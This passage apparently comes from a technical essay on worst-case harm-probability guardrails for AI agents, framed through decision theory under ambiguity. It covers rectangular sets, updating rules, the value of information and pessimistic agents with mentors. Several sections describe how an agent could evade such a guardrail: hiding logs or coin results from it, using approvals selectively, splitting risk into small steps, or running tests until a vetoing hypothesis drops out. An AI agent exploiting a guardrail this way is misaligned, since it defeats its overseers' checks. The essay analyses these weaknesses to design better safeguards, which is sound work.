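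The guardrail's choices also violate it, as a comparison of four plans shows. As in the earlier comparison with maxmin, we treat abstention as equivalent to a harm probability of C, here 0.015.

| Plan | Hypothesis 0 | Hypothesis 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart whatever the coin shows | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Restart only if X = 0 | 0.0165 | 0.0085 | 0.0165 |
| Restart only if X = 1 | 0.0085 | 0.0165 | 0.0165 |
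| Never restart | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

If the system will restart when X = 0, also restarting when X = 1 improves the worst case from 0.0165 to 0.01. But if it will abstain when X = 0, restarting when X = 1 worsens the worst case from 0.015 to 0.0165. So the best choice after one result depends on what the system would have done after the other. Restarting in both cases is a hedge, like flipping a coin to choose between betting on red and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. The hedge is lost after the toss because only one of the two cases remains.

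Economists have proposed several ways to deal with the reversal. Each gives up something different and leads to a different verdict on the restart.

### Rejecting the restart from the beginning

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by requiring a person's set of distributions to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for what is learned first with other members' probabilities after each possible result. Epstein and Schneider proved that a person who uses the maxmin rule at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she updates each member by Bayes' rule.

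The guardrail's two hypotheses do not form a rectangular set. A recombination can use hypothesis 0 after X = 0 and hypothesis 1 after X = 1. On this combined account, whichever server the coin picks has a 0.9 chance of being the one with the job. The harm probability before the toss is then

$$0.5\times 0.018+0.5\times 0.018=0.018$$

The opposite recombination gives 0.002. With both recombinations added, the highest harm probability is 0.018 before and after the toss, so the guardrail rejects the restart before the toss and has no approval to reverse afterward.

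Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the same repair in terms of a board of experts, each of whom can veto a change of policy. The board follows the unanimity rule when its members agree and the maxmin rule when they don't. To prevent reversals, the board admits new members whose opinions combine those of the old ones. For each new member, one old member supplies the odds of each possible discovery, and some old member, not necessarily the same one, supplies the opinion to hold after each discovery. Both old and new members have vetoes.

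With n experts and k possible discoveries, there are up to n^(k+1) such combinations, or a hundred billion if n and k are both ten. A program could avoid listing them all by finding the worst case after each discovery and then looking for the worst average of those figures. The extra vetoes would not weaken Bengio and colleagues' guarantee, because adding hypotheses to the credible set cannot lower the highest harm probability.

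The new members can hold opinions that all the evidence contradicts. In one of Bastianello and colleagues' examples, every expert agrees that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has exactly a 1/3 chance of being low, but how the other 2/3 divides between medium and high is unknown. A policy that works if sensitivity is medium or high therefore has a 2/3 chance of success, and a policy that works only if it is low has a 1/3 chance. The board will learn whether sensitivity is high. One expert is certain that it isn't, and another is certain that if it isn't high, it is low. A new member who combines these two opinions is certain that sensitivity is low, though neither expert believes this. With such members on the board, the first policy's worst-case chance of success is 0 and the second's is 1/9, so the board prefers the second policy, which every original expert thought was half as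 likely to succeed.

Bastianello and colleagues accept this result because, in their view, it reflects the extra ambiguity that the discovery would bring. A government seems to have little reason to accept it. Epstein and Schneider are more cautious about a similar case, in which applying their repair to an Ellsberg urn reverses the intuitive choice. They conclude that dynamic consistency may be problematic in some settings.

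Their method is more convincing when the uncertainty starts afresh at each step. In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by 1 in each period, and the person knows only a range for the chance that it goes up. If nothing ties the chance in one period to the chance in the next, every recombination is a real possibility. In the server case, the combined hypothesis belongs on the list if something could link the coin to the job, for instance if the job might move to whichever server the coin picks. If the coin is fair and nothing responds to it, the repair blocks a useful restart because of a scenario that no credible hypothesis supports.

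Epstein and Schneider themselves distinguish the probability laws that a person considers possible from the larger set that represents her preferences. The larger set includes extra laws to make backward reasoning work. This answers the complaint that nobody believes the combined account, but it also means that a veto based on one of these extra laws is not evidence of a real risk.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the person will learn and when. In Ellsberg's urn, the set of distributions with a fixed 1/3 chance of black is rectangular if she will learn whether the ball is black, but not if she will learn whether it is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't be free to ignore awkward kinds of information. A designer would face a practical version of this problem, because the guardrail would need a list of everything it might observe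 after approving an action and before the agent carries it out.

### Keeping the approval

Other repairs let the restart go ahead after the toss. They keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed choosing the updating rule so that the original plan stays optimal. In one version, as Siniscalchi explains it, the rule starts with the distributions under which the original plan was the best available. It finds the lowest expected utility that the rest of the plan has under any of them, given the new evidence. It then discards from the full set every distribution that gives the rest of the plan a lower expected utility than this minimum.

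For this purpose the set has to include mixtures of the guardrail's two hypotheses, so the probability that the job is on server 1 can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The best plan is to restart whichever way the coin lands. After X = 1, the method keeps the distributions in which the probability of server 1 is at most 0.75. The highest harm probability among them is 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015, which is just low enough to pass. After X = 0, it keeps those in which the probability of server 1 is at least 0.25, and the restart passes again.

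So the guardrail would discard hypothesis 1 if the coin picked server 1, and hypothesis 0 if it picked server 0, although the toss gives no evidence against either. It discards the hypothesis for predicting too much harm from the approved action, but such predictions are the reason for including the hypothesis in the set. If hypothesis 1 is true, there is an even chance that the guardrail discards it and approves an action with a harm probability of 0.018.

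Infra-Bayesianism, which uses the worst case to choose a whole policy, has a different updating rule. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains, each member of the set has two parts, a scaled probability distribution λμ and a fixed number b called the offset. When the agent observes an event L, the rule changes them as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr)$$

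Here L equals 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and g is the return of a history. The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second part adds to the offset the expected return from the histories that the observation has ruled out, which ordinary conditioning would discard. The rule then rescales the whole set, which does not change the ranking of options.

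The server example is simplest if we count harm instead of return. Suppose the policy was to restart whichever server the coin picked, and the coin picks server 1.

| | Offset from X = 0 | Restart now | Total if restarting | Abstain now | Total if abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 0 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.0165 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.0085 |

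The offset for hypothesis 0 is 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.009, the harm expected under that hypothesis from a restart of server 0. The worst total is 0.01 for restarting and 0.0165 for abstaining, so the restart goes ahead. These totals match those in the table of plans, which is why the rule never leads to a reversal.

Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's method, the infra-Bayesian rule keeps both hypotheses. But its verdict also depends on what the policy would have done after X = 0, which did not occur. If the policy had been to abstain after X = 0, both offsets would be 0.0075. The worst total would then be 0.0165 for restarting server 1 and 0.015 for abstaining, so the rule would abstain. Two systems with the same hypotheses and evidence could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same action because they would have acted differently if the coin had landed the other way.

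The unanimity rule can produce the same dependence. Before the toss, restarting is better than abstaining under both hypotheses. Afterwards, it is always better under one and worse under the other, so the rule doesn't rank the two options and the system stays with the status quo. The guardrail blocks the restart if abstention is still the status quo, but allows it if the earlier approval made the restart the status quo.

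### The sunk-cost objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it absurd to let a choice depend on branches that the evidence has ruled out. Their example uses the same urn and a person who values money in proportion to its amount. She first decides whether to pay 3 dollars for a bet that pays 10 dollars if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she chooses whether to win 10 dollars on black or on red.

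| Plan | Maxmin value in dollars |
|---|---|
| Pay the fee, then bet on red | 3.67 |
| Pay the fee, then bet on black | 0.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 0 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on red. If the fee were above 3.33, the best plan would be to keep the money and bet on black. So if she sticks to her plan, after learning that the ball is not yellow she bets on red if she has paid the fee and on black if she hasn't. Neither bet would get the fee back, and she knows the same things about the urn whether or not she paid. Her choice depends on a sunk cost, which economists teach students to ignore.

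Hanany and Klibanoff's method supports her choices by adjusting her beliefs. If she has paid, it discards every distribution in which red has less than a 1/6 chance, so after "not yellow" the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If she hasn't paid, it discards nothing, and the chance of red after "not yellow" lies between 0 and 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask how a rational person could justify this. Her beliefs should change in response to evidence, not payoffs she can no longer receive.

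Siniscalchi answers that the approach is meant to work this way. Anyone who gives up consequentialism has already decided that the context of a choice matters, so pointing this out is no further objection. He also argues that the fee is a distraction, because with a fee of zero the person would still bet on red in one branch and on black in the other. The fee only determines which branch she enters, and her later choice depends on what yellow would have paid.

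He nevertheless shares some of their doubts, and offers an example that he finds more troubling. An urn of 90 balls has 30 black ones and at most 30 red ones, and the rest are yellow. A person learns that a ball drawn from the urn is not yellow, then bets on black or red. If yellow would have paid 1, betting on red was an optimal plan, and Hanany and Klibanoff's method discards every distribution except the one that gives each colour a 1/3 chance, so she now treats black and red as equally likely. If yellow would have paid nothing, the method keeps all the distributions, and the odds remain ambiguous. Yet she has the same information in both cases. Ellsberg took ambiguity to depend on the quality of a person's information, and Siniscalchi thinks it is a lot to accept for dynamic consistency if ambiguity can also depend on a prize she can no longer win.

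Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that a person can be inconsistent only about situations that she planned for. He imagines an investor in a drug company that may or may not announce whether its trial went badly. If she thinks that the company might say nothing, her preferences today also reflect that case, so they need not match the preferences she would have after the announcement. Hill constructs a set of distributions for her, with a 2/3 chance of no announcement, that gives Ellsberg's choices without inconsistency.

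Hill proves that if she is certain the announcement will come, consistency requires her set to be rectangular, which rules out the Ellsberg preferences that generate the conflict. The same reasoning would keep the sunk-cost example from arising, since the person in it knows she will hear whether the ball is yellow.

If nobody expected the guardrail to see the result of the toss before the restart, Hill's reply implies that the first verdict was never a plan for what to do after seeing the result, so the later veto does not break a plan. If the designer knew the result would arrive, Hill's argument leads back to the rectangular set and a veto from the start. Hill shows that a person can be ambiguity-averse and consistent, but in both cases the guardrail still vetoes the restart after the toss.

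### Planning around the reversal

A consistent planner accepts that her preferences will change. She works out what she would do at each later point, then chooses the best plan among those she would carry out. She keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency. Economists often describe consistent planning as a game between a person's earlier and later selves, but Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, derives it from assumptions about one person's preferences over whole decision trees.

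The alternative is to ignore the coming reversal, which can do harm. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, a person pays a small fee to enter a branch in which she plans to end up with f4. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she changes her mind and ends up with f3 minus the fee. She could have had f3 without paying the fee, so she is worse off whatever the colour of the ball. Siniscalchi agrees that such behaviour is irrational.

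A guardrail could waste effort in the same way. Suppose the agent has to spend an hour moving users off both servers before the toss. The guardrail approves the plan and the agent does the work, but after the toss the guardrail rejects the restart whichever way the coin landed, so the hour is wasted. With consistent planning, the guardrail would check at the start whether the restart could still pass after the toss. Because it couldn't, the agent would never begin the work.

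This needs no extra hypotheses, and the guardrail still correctly reports 0.01 for a restart that goes ahead without anyone looking at the coin. The difference matters if the company can arrange for the coin to trigger the restart automatically. A consistent planner would value that arrangement, and might even prefer not to see how the coin lands, whereas someone using the rectangular set for the original sequence would see no benefit in committing to the restart.

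### Whether a guardrail should reverse itself

A guardrail that reverses an approval should be judged by whether the reversal harms the people who rely on it. Much of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's debate with Siniscalchi is about whether a person would be embarrassed by her choices once she had thought them over. That test is no use for a guardrail, because a guardrail has no preferences to reconsider.

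Both of the guardrail's verdicts are based on correct figures. Before the toss, the harm probability is 0.01 whichever hypothesis is true. Afterwards it is either 0.002 or 0.018, and nobody knows which. A designer who promises that no action will go ahead when its true harm probability is above 0.015 must then block the restart. Keeping the earlier approval for the sake of consistency would break that promise if hypothesis 1 is true and the coin has picked server 1, or if hypothesis 0 is true and the coin has picked server 0. The reversal is therefore a drawback of promising to limit harm at every moment, not a mistake in keeping the promise.

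The veto has a real drawback, though. If the company went ahead after every toss, half of its restarts would have a harm probability of 0.018 and the other half 0.002. In the long run, 1 per cent of restarts would do harm under either hypothesis, which is well within the threshold. Someone who cares only about the total amount of harm would say that the veto blocks all of these restarts when it isn't needed to meet the threshold.

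The best reason to check again after the toss is that the agent may not go ahead every time. Suppose it knows where the job usually runs, and uses its approval only when the coin picks that server. Every restart it carries out then has a harm probability of 0.018. The figure of 0.01 was correct for a restart that follows the coin automatically, but not for one the agent can skip after seeing the result. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee holds however the agent chooses its actions, because the check uses the latest evidence. An approval that stays valid after new evidence would lose this protection.

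If the designer can combine the toss and the restart into a single automatic step, the guardrail can safely approve that step at 0.01. Otherwise the guardrail should check the restart just before the agent carries it out. To limit the damage, the veto should be predicted before anyone spends time on preparations.

Because evidence can change which hypotheses are in the credible set, the worst-case veto is also open to a reversal in the other direction. With a fixed set this can't happen. If every member gives an acceptable harm probability after every possible result, then each member's figure beforehand, which is an average of those, is acceptable too. But suppose hypothesis A has a posterior of 0.99 and predicts no harm, while hypothesis B has a posterior of 0.01. A test will come out positive with probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B. Under B, the action does harm with probability 0.1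 after a positive result and never after a negative one. With α at 0.01 and C at 0.015, the three checks come out as follows:

| Time of the check | Posterior of B | B in the credible set? | Highest harm probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.01 | Yes | 0.05 | Reject |
| After a positive result | 0.0056 | No | 0 | Allow |
| After a negative result | 0.048 | Yes | 0 | Allow |

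The guardrail rejects the action at first and then allows it whatever the test shows. This is more worrying than the coin example because it ends in an approval. If B is true and the test is positive, the action goes ahead with a harm probability of 0.1. The guarantee limits how often the true hypothesis can leave the set, but if B has a prior of 0.01, the guarantee sets no useful limit at α = 0.01. At α = 0.0001, the chance that B ever leaves if it is true is at most 1 per cent. In this example, the guardrail would then keep rejecting the action after a positive result. With too large an α, an agent whose action is vetoed could gain by running harmless-looking tests until the hypothesis behind the veto left the set.

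### Risk that adds up over a plan

Checking each action at the last moment does not limit the harm from a whole plan. In the earlier example of 25 actions with a harm probability of 0.1 each, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would approve every action and reverse none of the approvals, although the chance that at least one causes harm is about 93 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of steps. The chance that at least one step does harm is at most the sum of the steps' harm probabilities, so a project with 25 steps and a limit of 0.05 would need a threshold of 0.002 per step. This threshold can be much too strict, because different hypotheses may give the highest harm probability at different steps. Suppose the agent in the server example wants to restart both servers, one after the other. The worst-case harm probability is 0.018 for each restart,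 which adds up to 0.036. But the job is on exactly one of the servers, so the harm probability for the pair is 0.02 under either hypothesis.

A designer could instead keep a running total, for each hypothesis, of the harm probabilities it assigns to the actions the agent takes, and block any action that would push a credible hypothesis's total over the project's limit. With a limit of 0.025, both restarts would pass. The probability that the project does harm would then stay within the limit, apart from the small chance that the true hypothesis drops out of the credible set.

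Such a guardrail would not be consequentialist. It might reject the last step of a project because of risks the agent took in earlier steps, even if none of them caused harm and the last step would pass on its own. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could call that a sunk-cost error, since those risks are over. But there is a good reason to count them here that doesn't apply to the person with the urn. If the guardrail started from zero at every step, an agent could get any amount of risk approved by dividing it into small enough pieces.

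## When the rule prefers less information

If a maxmin planner foresees that a piece of evidence will make her abandon her best plan, she may prefer not to receive it, even if it is free. People who maximise expected utility never have this reason to avoid evidence.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a person who will use it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin picks one urn, and a person may take a bet that wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. If she has to decide without knowing which urn was picked, betting has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If she can find out first, she will bet when the urn is X and decline when it is Y,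 which has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

For the general proof, write f(j, k) for the probability of receiving evidence k multiplied by the expected utility of option j given that evidence. Without the evidence, she has to choose one option for all cases. With it, she can choose the best option in each case, and

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side is the value of seeing the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The inequality holds because, whatever the evidence turns out to be, the best option given that evidence is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without it.

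The theorem is about what she can expect in advance, so she may still be unlucky and learn that the urn is Y, which lowers her prospects from 1 to 0. It also requires the evidence to be free in the strict sense that learning it doesn't change how much she values the outcomes. Bradley and Steele give an example of evidence that isn't free in this sense: someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* hears who did it.

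Good also assumed that the decision maker is certain she will update by Bayes' rule. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that without this certainty, even a person who maximises expected utility can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. This could matter for a guardrail whose posterior comes from a neural network, because its designer can't be sure that the network will update correctly.

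### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the theorem fails for ambiguity-averse people, using an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow. A person wins 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. She can also pick either black or red and win 10 if the ball is that color. Before picking, she decides whether to find out if the ball is yellow. She values money in proportion to its amount and updates each probability distribution in her set by Bayes' rule.

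| Decision at the start | Bet she will then choose | Maxmin value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Don't find out | Red | 6.67 |
| Find out | Black, if the ball isn't yellow | 3.33 |

If she doesn't find out whether the ball is yellow, she bets on red, because red and yellow together have a known 2/3 chance. If she learns that it isn't yellow, she switches to black, as in the earlier example with this urn. She can foresee this switch, so she knows that finding out means she wins on black or yellow. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, and her chance of winning is 1/3. She would therefore pay up to 3.33 not to be told.

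Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose to ignore data should be embarrassed. They also find the result odd because economists often justify models of ambiguity by citing a lack of reliable information. If that lack is the problem, information should be worth at least as much under ambiguity as under ordinary risk.

### Information and commitment

Siniscalchi replies that the two options differ in more than information. If she doesn't find out, she can be sure of carrying out the plan she now thinks best, but if she does, her later preferences will decide what she does. To measure the value of information alone, we have to let her commit to a plan in both cases. She would then commit to red, which is worth 6.67 whether or not she finds out. So the information is worth nothing in this example, and the 3.33 is the value of being able to commit.

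Siniscalchi also points out that the example is a poor test, because no use of the information could improve on 6.67. In his modified version, yellow no longer wins automatically. The person chooses between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on red, and if she finds out whether the ball is yellow, she does so before choosing.

| Situation | What she does | Maxmin value at the start |
|---|---|---|
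| No information | Bets on black or yellow | 3.33 |
| Information, with commitment | Bets on red unless the ball is yellow | 6.67 |
| Information, without commitment | Bets on black or yellow whatever she learns | 3.33 |

In this example, information is worth 3.33 if she can commit and nothing if she can't. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, being unable to commit removes only part of the information's value.

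If an agent decides in advance how to respond to each possible signal, and its preferences are complete and transitive, information can never hurt it, because it can plan to ignore the information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives a stronger result for a maxmin agent that commits in this way. If the information is well chosen, more of it always raises the value of the decision until the agent does as well as it would with full information, and each further amount adds no more than the one before.

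Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't think a wish for commitment excuses the person with the urn for preferring less information. A smoker who flushes away her cigarettes is protecting herself from a craving she can't reason away, whereas the person with the urn is protecting herself from her own way of thinking about uncertainty, which she can change. Siniscalchi answers that if she disliked the choices her decision rule leads to, she would already have given it up, and that she has no reason to be embarrassed by preferences she still has after thinking them over.

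The numbers support Siniscalchi's view that the decision maker is paying for commitment. But unless she has another way to commit, she will still pay up to 3.33 to anyone who can keep the news from her.

Critics of maxmin offer a version of this problem with small bets on a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and a second costs the same and pays $1.10 on tails. Each loses 6 cents on average in its worst case, so a maxmin agent refuses either one on its own. But if a fair coin decides which bet the agent gets, and the agent has to accept before seeing the result, accepting is worth 5 cents on average whatever the first coin's bias. If the agent saw the result first, it would refuse the bet, so it would pay almost 5 cents not to look. An agent that expected many such offers would do better to change its own decision rule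 in advance.

This criticism is fair if the offers don't depend on the bias. But if the person offering the bets knows the bias and chooses which bet to offer, even an expected-utility maximiser may do well to refuse any bet offered.

### A committee that would rather not know

Teddy Seidenfeld treated the problem generally for the maxmin rule in 2004, and returned to it in 2008 with Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that ignoring information can be better because it avoids dilation. Bradley and Steele ask whether any reasonable rule for sets of probabilities escapes the problem. In a variant of their urn example, ten black and ten white marbles are split between urns X and Y, ten to each, in an unknown way. Before the agent learns which urn the marble comes from, the chance of black is exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards,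 the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3, so a maxmin agent declines it and gets 0. The agent would therefore pay up to 1 not to learn which urn it is.

They then describe the agent as a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Either of them, deciding alone, would want to know which urn it was, because that would raise the value of the bet from 1 to 1.5. But if the committee goes by its most pessimistic member, each knows that the other will block the bet once they learn which urn it is. They therefore agree not to find out, since the committee would not use the information.

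Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every member. Once the committee knows the urn, this rule allows it either to bet or not to bet, so Mrs Black can't predict what it will do. By her own probabilities, finding out might be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the committee's later choices. Paying a small fee to avoid finding out is worth slightly less than 1, so it is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than finding out.

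They prove that under this rule an agent never has to refuse free evidence. Whatever the evidence shows, the committee may choose any member's favourite option. So one of the possible values a member gives to finding out is the value she would get if she made the choice herself, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not finding out. The members can therefore never all rate not finding out as better. The rule sometimes permits paying to stay ignorant, but Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can avoid that.

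A guardrail can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to give a verdict. When the hypotheses differ on whether an action is acceptable, the worst-case veto always abstains, which everyone can foresee. If the committee always declined the bet when it disagreed, the only value left on Mrs Black's list would be 0, and she would again prefer not to find out.

### Who decides what the guardrail sees

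The worst-case veto uses whatever evidence it has and does not itself exclude any. The designer, the operator or the agent decides what evidence it gets, and any of them might gain by withholding some.

In the two-server example, the restart has a harm probability of 0.01 under both hypotheses before the coin toss. After the toss, the guardrail rejects the restart whichever server the coin picked. If abstention is again equivalent to a harm probability of 0.015, a designer who judged the system by the guardrail's own rule would accept an increase in harm probability of up to 0.005 to keep the result of the toss hidden. An agent with the goal of restarting a server would also have a reason to keep the result hidden.

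Agents can also gain by hiding evidence from an average-harm veto. Suppose that an unread log is equally likely to show that an action has a harm probability of 0.02 or of zero. With a threshold of 0.015, the guardrail approves the action if nobody reads the log, because the average is 0.01. If somebody reads it, the guardrail approves only half the time. An agent that cares only about approval would rather leave the log unread. The designer would want it read, because that lowers the expected loss from 0.01 to 0.0075, counting each abstention as a loss of 0.015. Under the worst-case rule, the designer sometimes has a reason to help the agent hide evidence, which by Good's theorem never happens when she goes by averages.

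She should not hide the evidence from the guardrail unless she can also hide it from the agent. Otherwise the agent could use its approval only when the tosses make the restart riskier than the guardrail's figure of 0.01. A safe policy is to show the guardrail everything the agent can act on. This blocks some restarts that would have been acceptable on average, but it prevents the agent from exploiting information the guardrail lacks.

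Other people may gain by sending the guardrail confusing evidence. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, describes a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo. A new policy is equally likely to be better or worse than the status quo, and the voter will reject it only if the chance that it is worse is at least 2/3. If the politician designs a policy experiment whose workings the voter understands, he can get her to keep the status quo at most three quarters of the time. But suppose the experiment reveals the truth in one of two opposite codes, and the voter doesn't know which. Whatever message she receives, one of the codes implies that the new policy is worse. If she follows the maxmin rule and updates each distribution separately, she always keeps the status quo.

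Cheng proves that the politician gains nothing from the ambiguity if he and the voter both use maxmin and the voter sticks to the plan she judged best in advance. A guardrail that rechecks each action doesn't stick to such a plan. Someone who wanted to disable a company's AI system could send its guardrail alarms that might mean danger or might mean the opposite. An alarm of either kind could then block an action that would have passed without it. This trick would cause needless vetoes but would not get dangerous actions approved, and it would stop working once the company could tell from past records what the alarms meant.

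### Vetoes that prevent their own correction

A guardrail can also lack evidence because it has blocked the only action that would produce any. In the file example, the deletion has a 0.001 probability of causing harm under hypothesis A and a 0.5 probability under hypothesis B. B has a posterior of only 0.01, which is just enough for a veto at α = 0.01. Suppose the agent proposes a similar deletion every week, whether one deletion causes harm is independent of whether the others do, and the two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything else.

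If A is true, a single deletion would probably settle the matter. When nothing goes wrong, B's posterior falls to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.01\times 0.5+0.99\times 0.999}\approx 0.005$$

B then leaves the credible set, and the veto ends. But the guardrail never allows the first deletion. Without that deletion, every observation multiplies the posteriors of A and B by the same factor, so B stays at 0.01 and the guardrail rejects the deletion every week for as long as the system runs. With α at 0.0001, it would take seven harmless deletions in a row to remove B.

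This is different from paying to avoid information, because it can happen even if everyone involved wants to know whether the files are still in use and nobody foresees a change of mind. It can also happen without ambiguity aversion. With a harm threshold of 0.01, the average-harm veto would get stuck in the same way if B's posterior were above about 0.018. The worst-case veto is more prone to it because a hypothesis needs so little weight to block an action, and because Bengio and colleagues' guarantee keeps the true hypothesis in the credible set but doesn't ensure that false ones are removed.

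Both vetoes also leave out the value of what an action would reveal. The first deletion has an average harm probability of about 0.006, and there is a 99 per cent chance that B is false and that every later deletion is nearly harmless. Someone planning for the whole year would weigh that risk against that chance, but a guardrail that checks one action at a time only compares the harm with C.

The veto can correct itself if the evidence doesn't depend on the blocked action. The servers' logs, for instance, show where the job usually runs even if nobody restarts anything. Without such a record, the designer can look for a different action that is safe under every credible hypothesis but has different results under each. The agent could move the files into a folder from which the system restores them as soon as a program tries to open them. If that has a harm probability of 0.005 under B, the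 veto allows it. If B also gives an even chance that some program will try to open the files within a week, a week in which none does is about as informative as a harmless deletion.

Data from elsewhere can also help, but they must be interpreted carefully. Records of engineers deleting old files without trouble don't count against B if the engineers deleted only files they had checked by hand, because B predicts the same records in that case. A successful test of the deletion on a copy of the server is good evidence against B if the copy includes every program that might need the files. But a hypothesis under which the copy leaves one out also predicts that the test will succeed, so the test can't remove that hypothesis from the set.

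### Cohen and Hutter's mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that always plans for the worst case. Such an agent has little reason to explore, so they gave it a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

The agent has a posterior over world-models, which predict observations and rewards from its past and its next action. In Cohen and Hutter's notation, it ranks the models by posterior and keeps the most probable ones until their combined posterior is greater than a number β. If four models have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, a β of 0.85 keeps the first two and a β of 0.95 keeps the first three. A higher β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic, as a lower α does for the veto. The agent then looks for the policy

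$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where 𝓜ₜ^β is the set of models it has kept and V is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that policy π would earn under model ν. This is the maxmin rule applied to whole policies.

The agent also has a second posterior, over models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it estimates how well the mentor would do and compares this with the worst-case value of its own best policy. The better the mentor compares, the more likely the agent is to let the mentor choose the action. The agent then learns from the result. This avoids the problem of blocked learning, because the mentor can take actions that the agent would rule out based on its own worst case.

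Cohen and Hutter prove two main results, both of which assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. The first is that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands a step over to the mentor tends to zero. The second, as Cohen puts it in his thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing any given new event that its mentor would never cause. The designers don't have to list these events or even think of them.

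The safety result relies on the same fact that keeps B under consideration in the file example. A copy of the true world-model could have one extra clause, under which all rewards stop if a certain event ever happens. Until the event happens, the copy predicts as well as the original, so no evidence can lower its posterior relative to the original's. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined posterior below 1 − β. If β is high enough, the agent therefore has to include the copy, and any policy that risks the event has a very bad worst case. The agent avoids things that have never happened because it has no evidence about them, and the mentor decides which of them it gets to learn about.

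The amount of pessimism is hard to choose. Cohen writes in a summary of the work that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and is almost certainly less likely to outperform a human, though he has not tried to prove the second point. If β were set at a level that made its designers confident in its safety, the agent might hand over every step for as long as anyone used it. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, he concedes that an agent can't act at all if there is a plausible story in which each of its actions ends badly. More training data can help, because every plausible story then has to be consistent with some actions having turned out well.

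Making the agent explore everything for itself would be worse. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the environment, such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. To meet that guarantee, the agent has to keep trying things that look bad, in case it is wrong about them, and if the environment contains traps, it will eventually fall into one.

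A worst-case veto has no mentor, but its fallback can provide some of the evidence a mentor would. The system learns nothing about a rejected action if it abstains by doing nothing. If it instead passes the task to an engineer, she may delete the files herself after considering the risk, and the guardrail can use the result as evidence. She needs to record how she chose the files, because a harmless deletion is only weak evidence against B if she already knew that nothing used them. Somebody also has to accept the risk of the first deletion, which has a 0.5 chance of causing harm if B is true.

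## Overcaution and paralysis

Critics often say that cautious rules lead to paralysis, but they use the word for several different problems. A guardrail may veto every action the agent proposes. A rule may fail to rank the options and so provide no guidance. Or doing nothing may be so dangerous that no option is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues' experiment with the worst-case veto shows how easily a guardrail can veto everything.

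### The exploding bandit

In machine learning, a bandit is a simple test problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and tries to learn which ones give the highest random rewards. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the bandit explodes and the episode ends if any single reward is above a fixed limit. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most likely to cause an explosion, which imitates cases where something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

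There are 10 arms. Each has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. For example, if an arm has features 1, 4 and 7, and the hidden list contains 4, 7 and 9, the arm's average reward is 2. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and all have the same prior.

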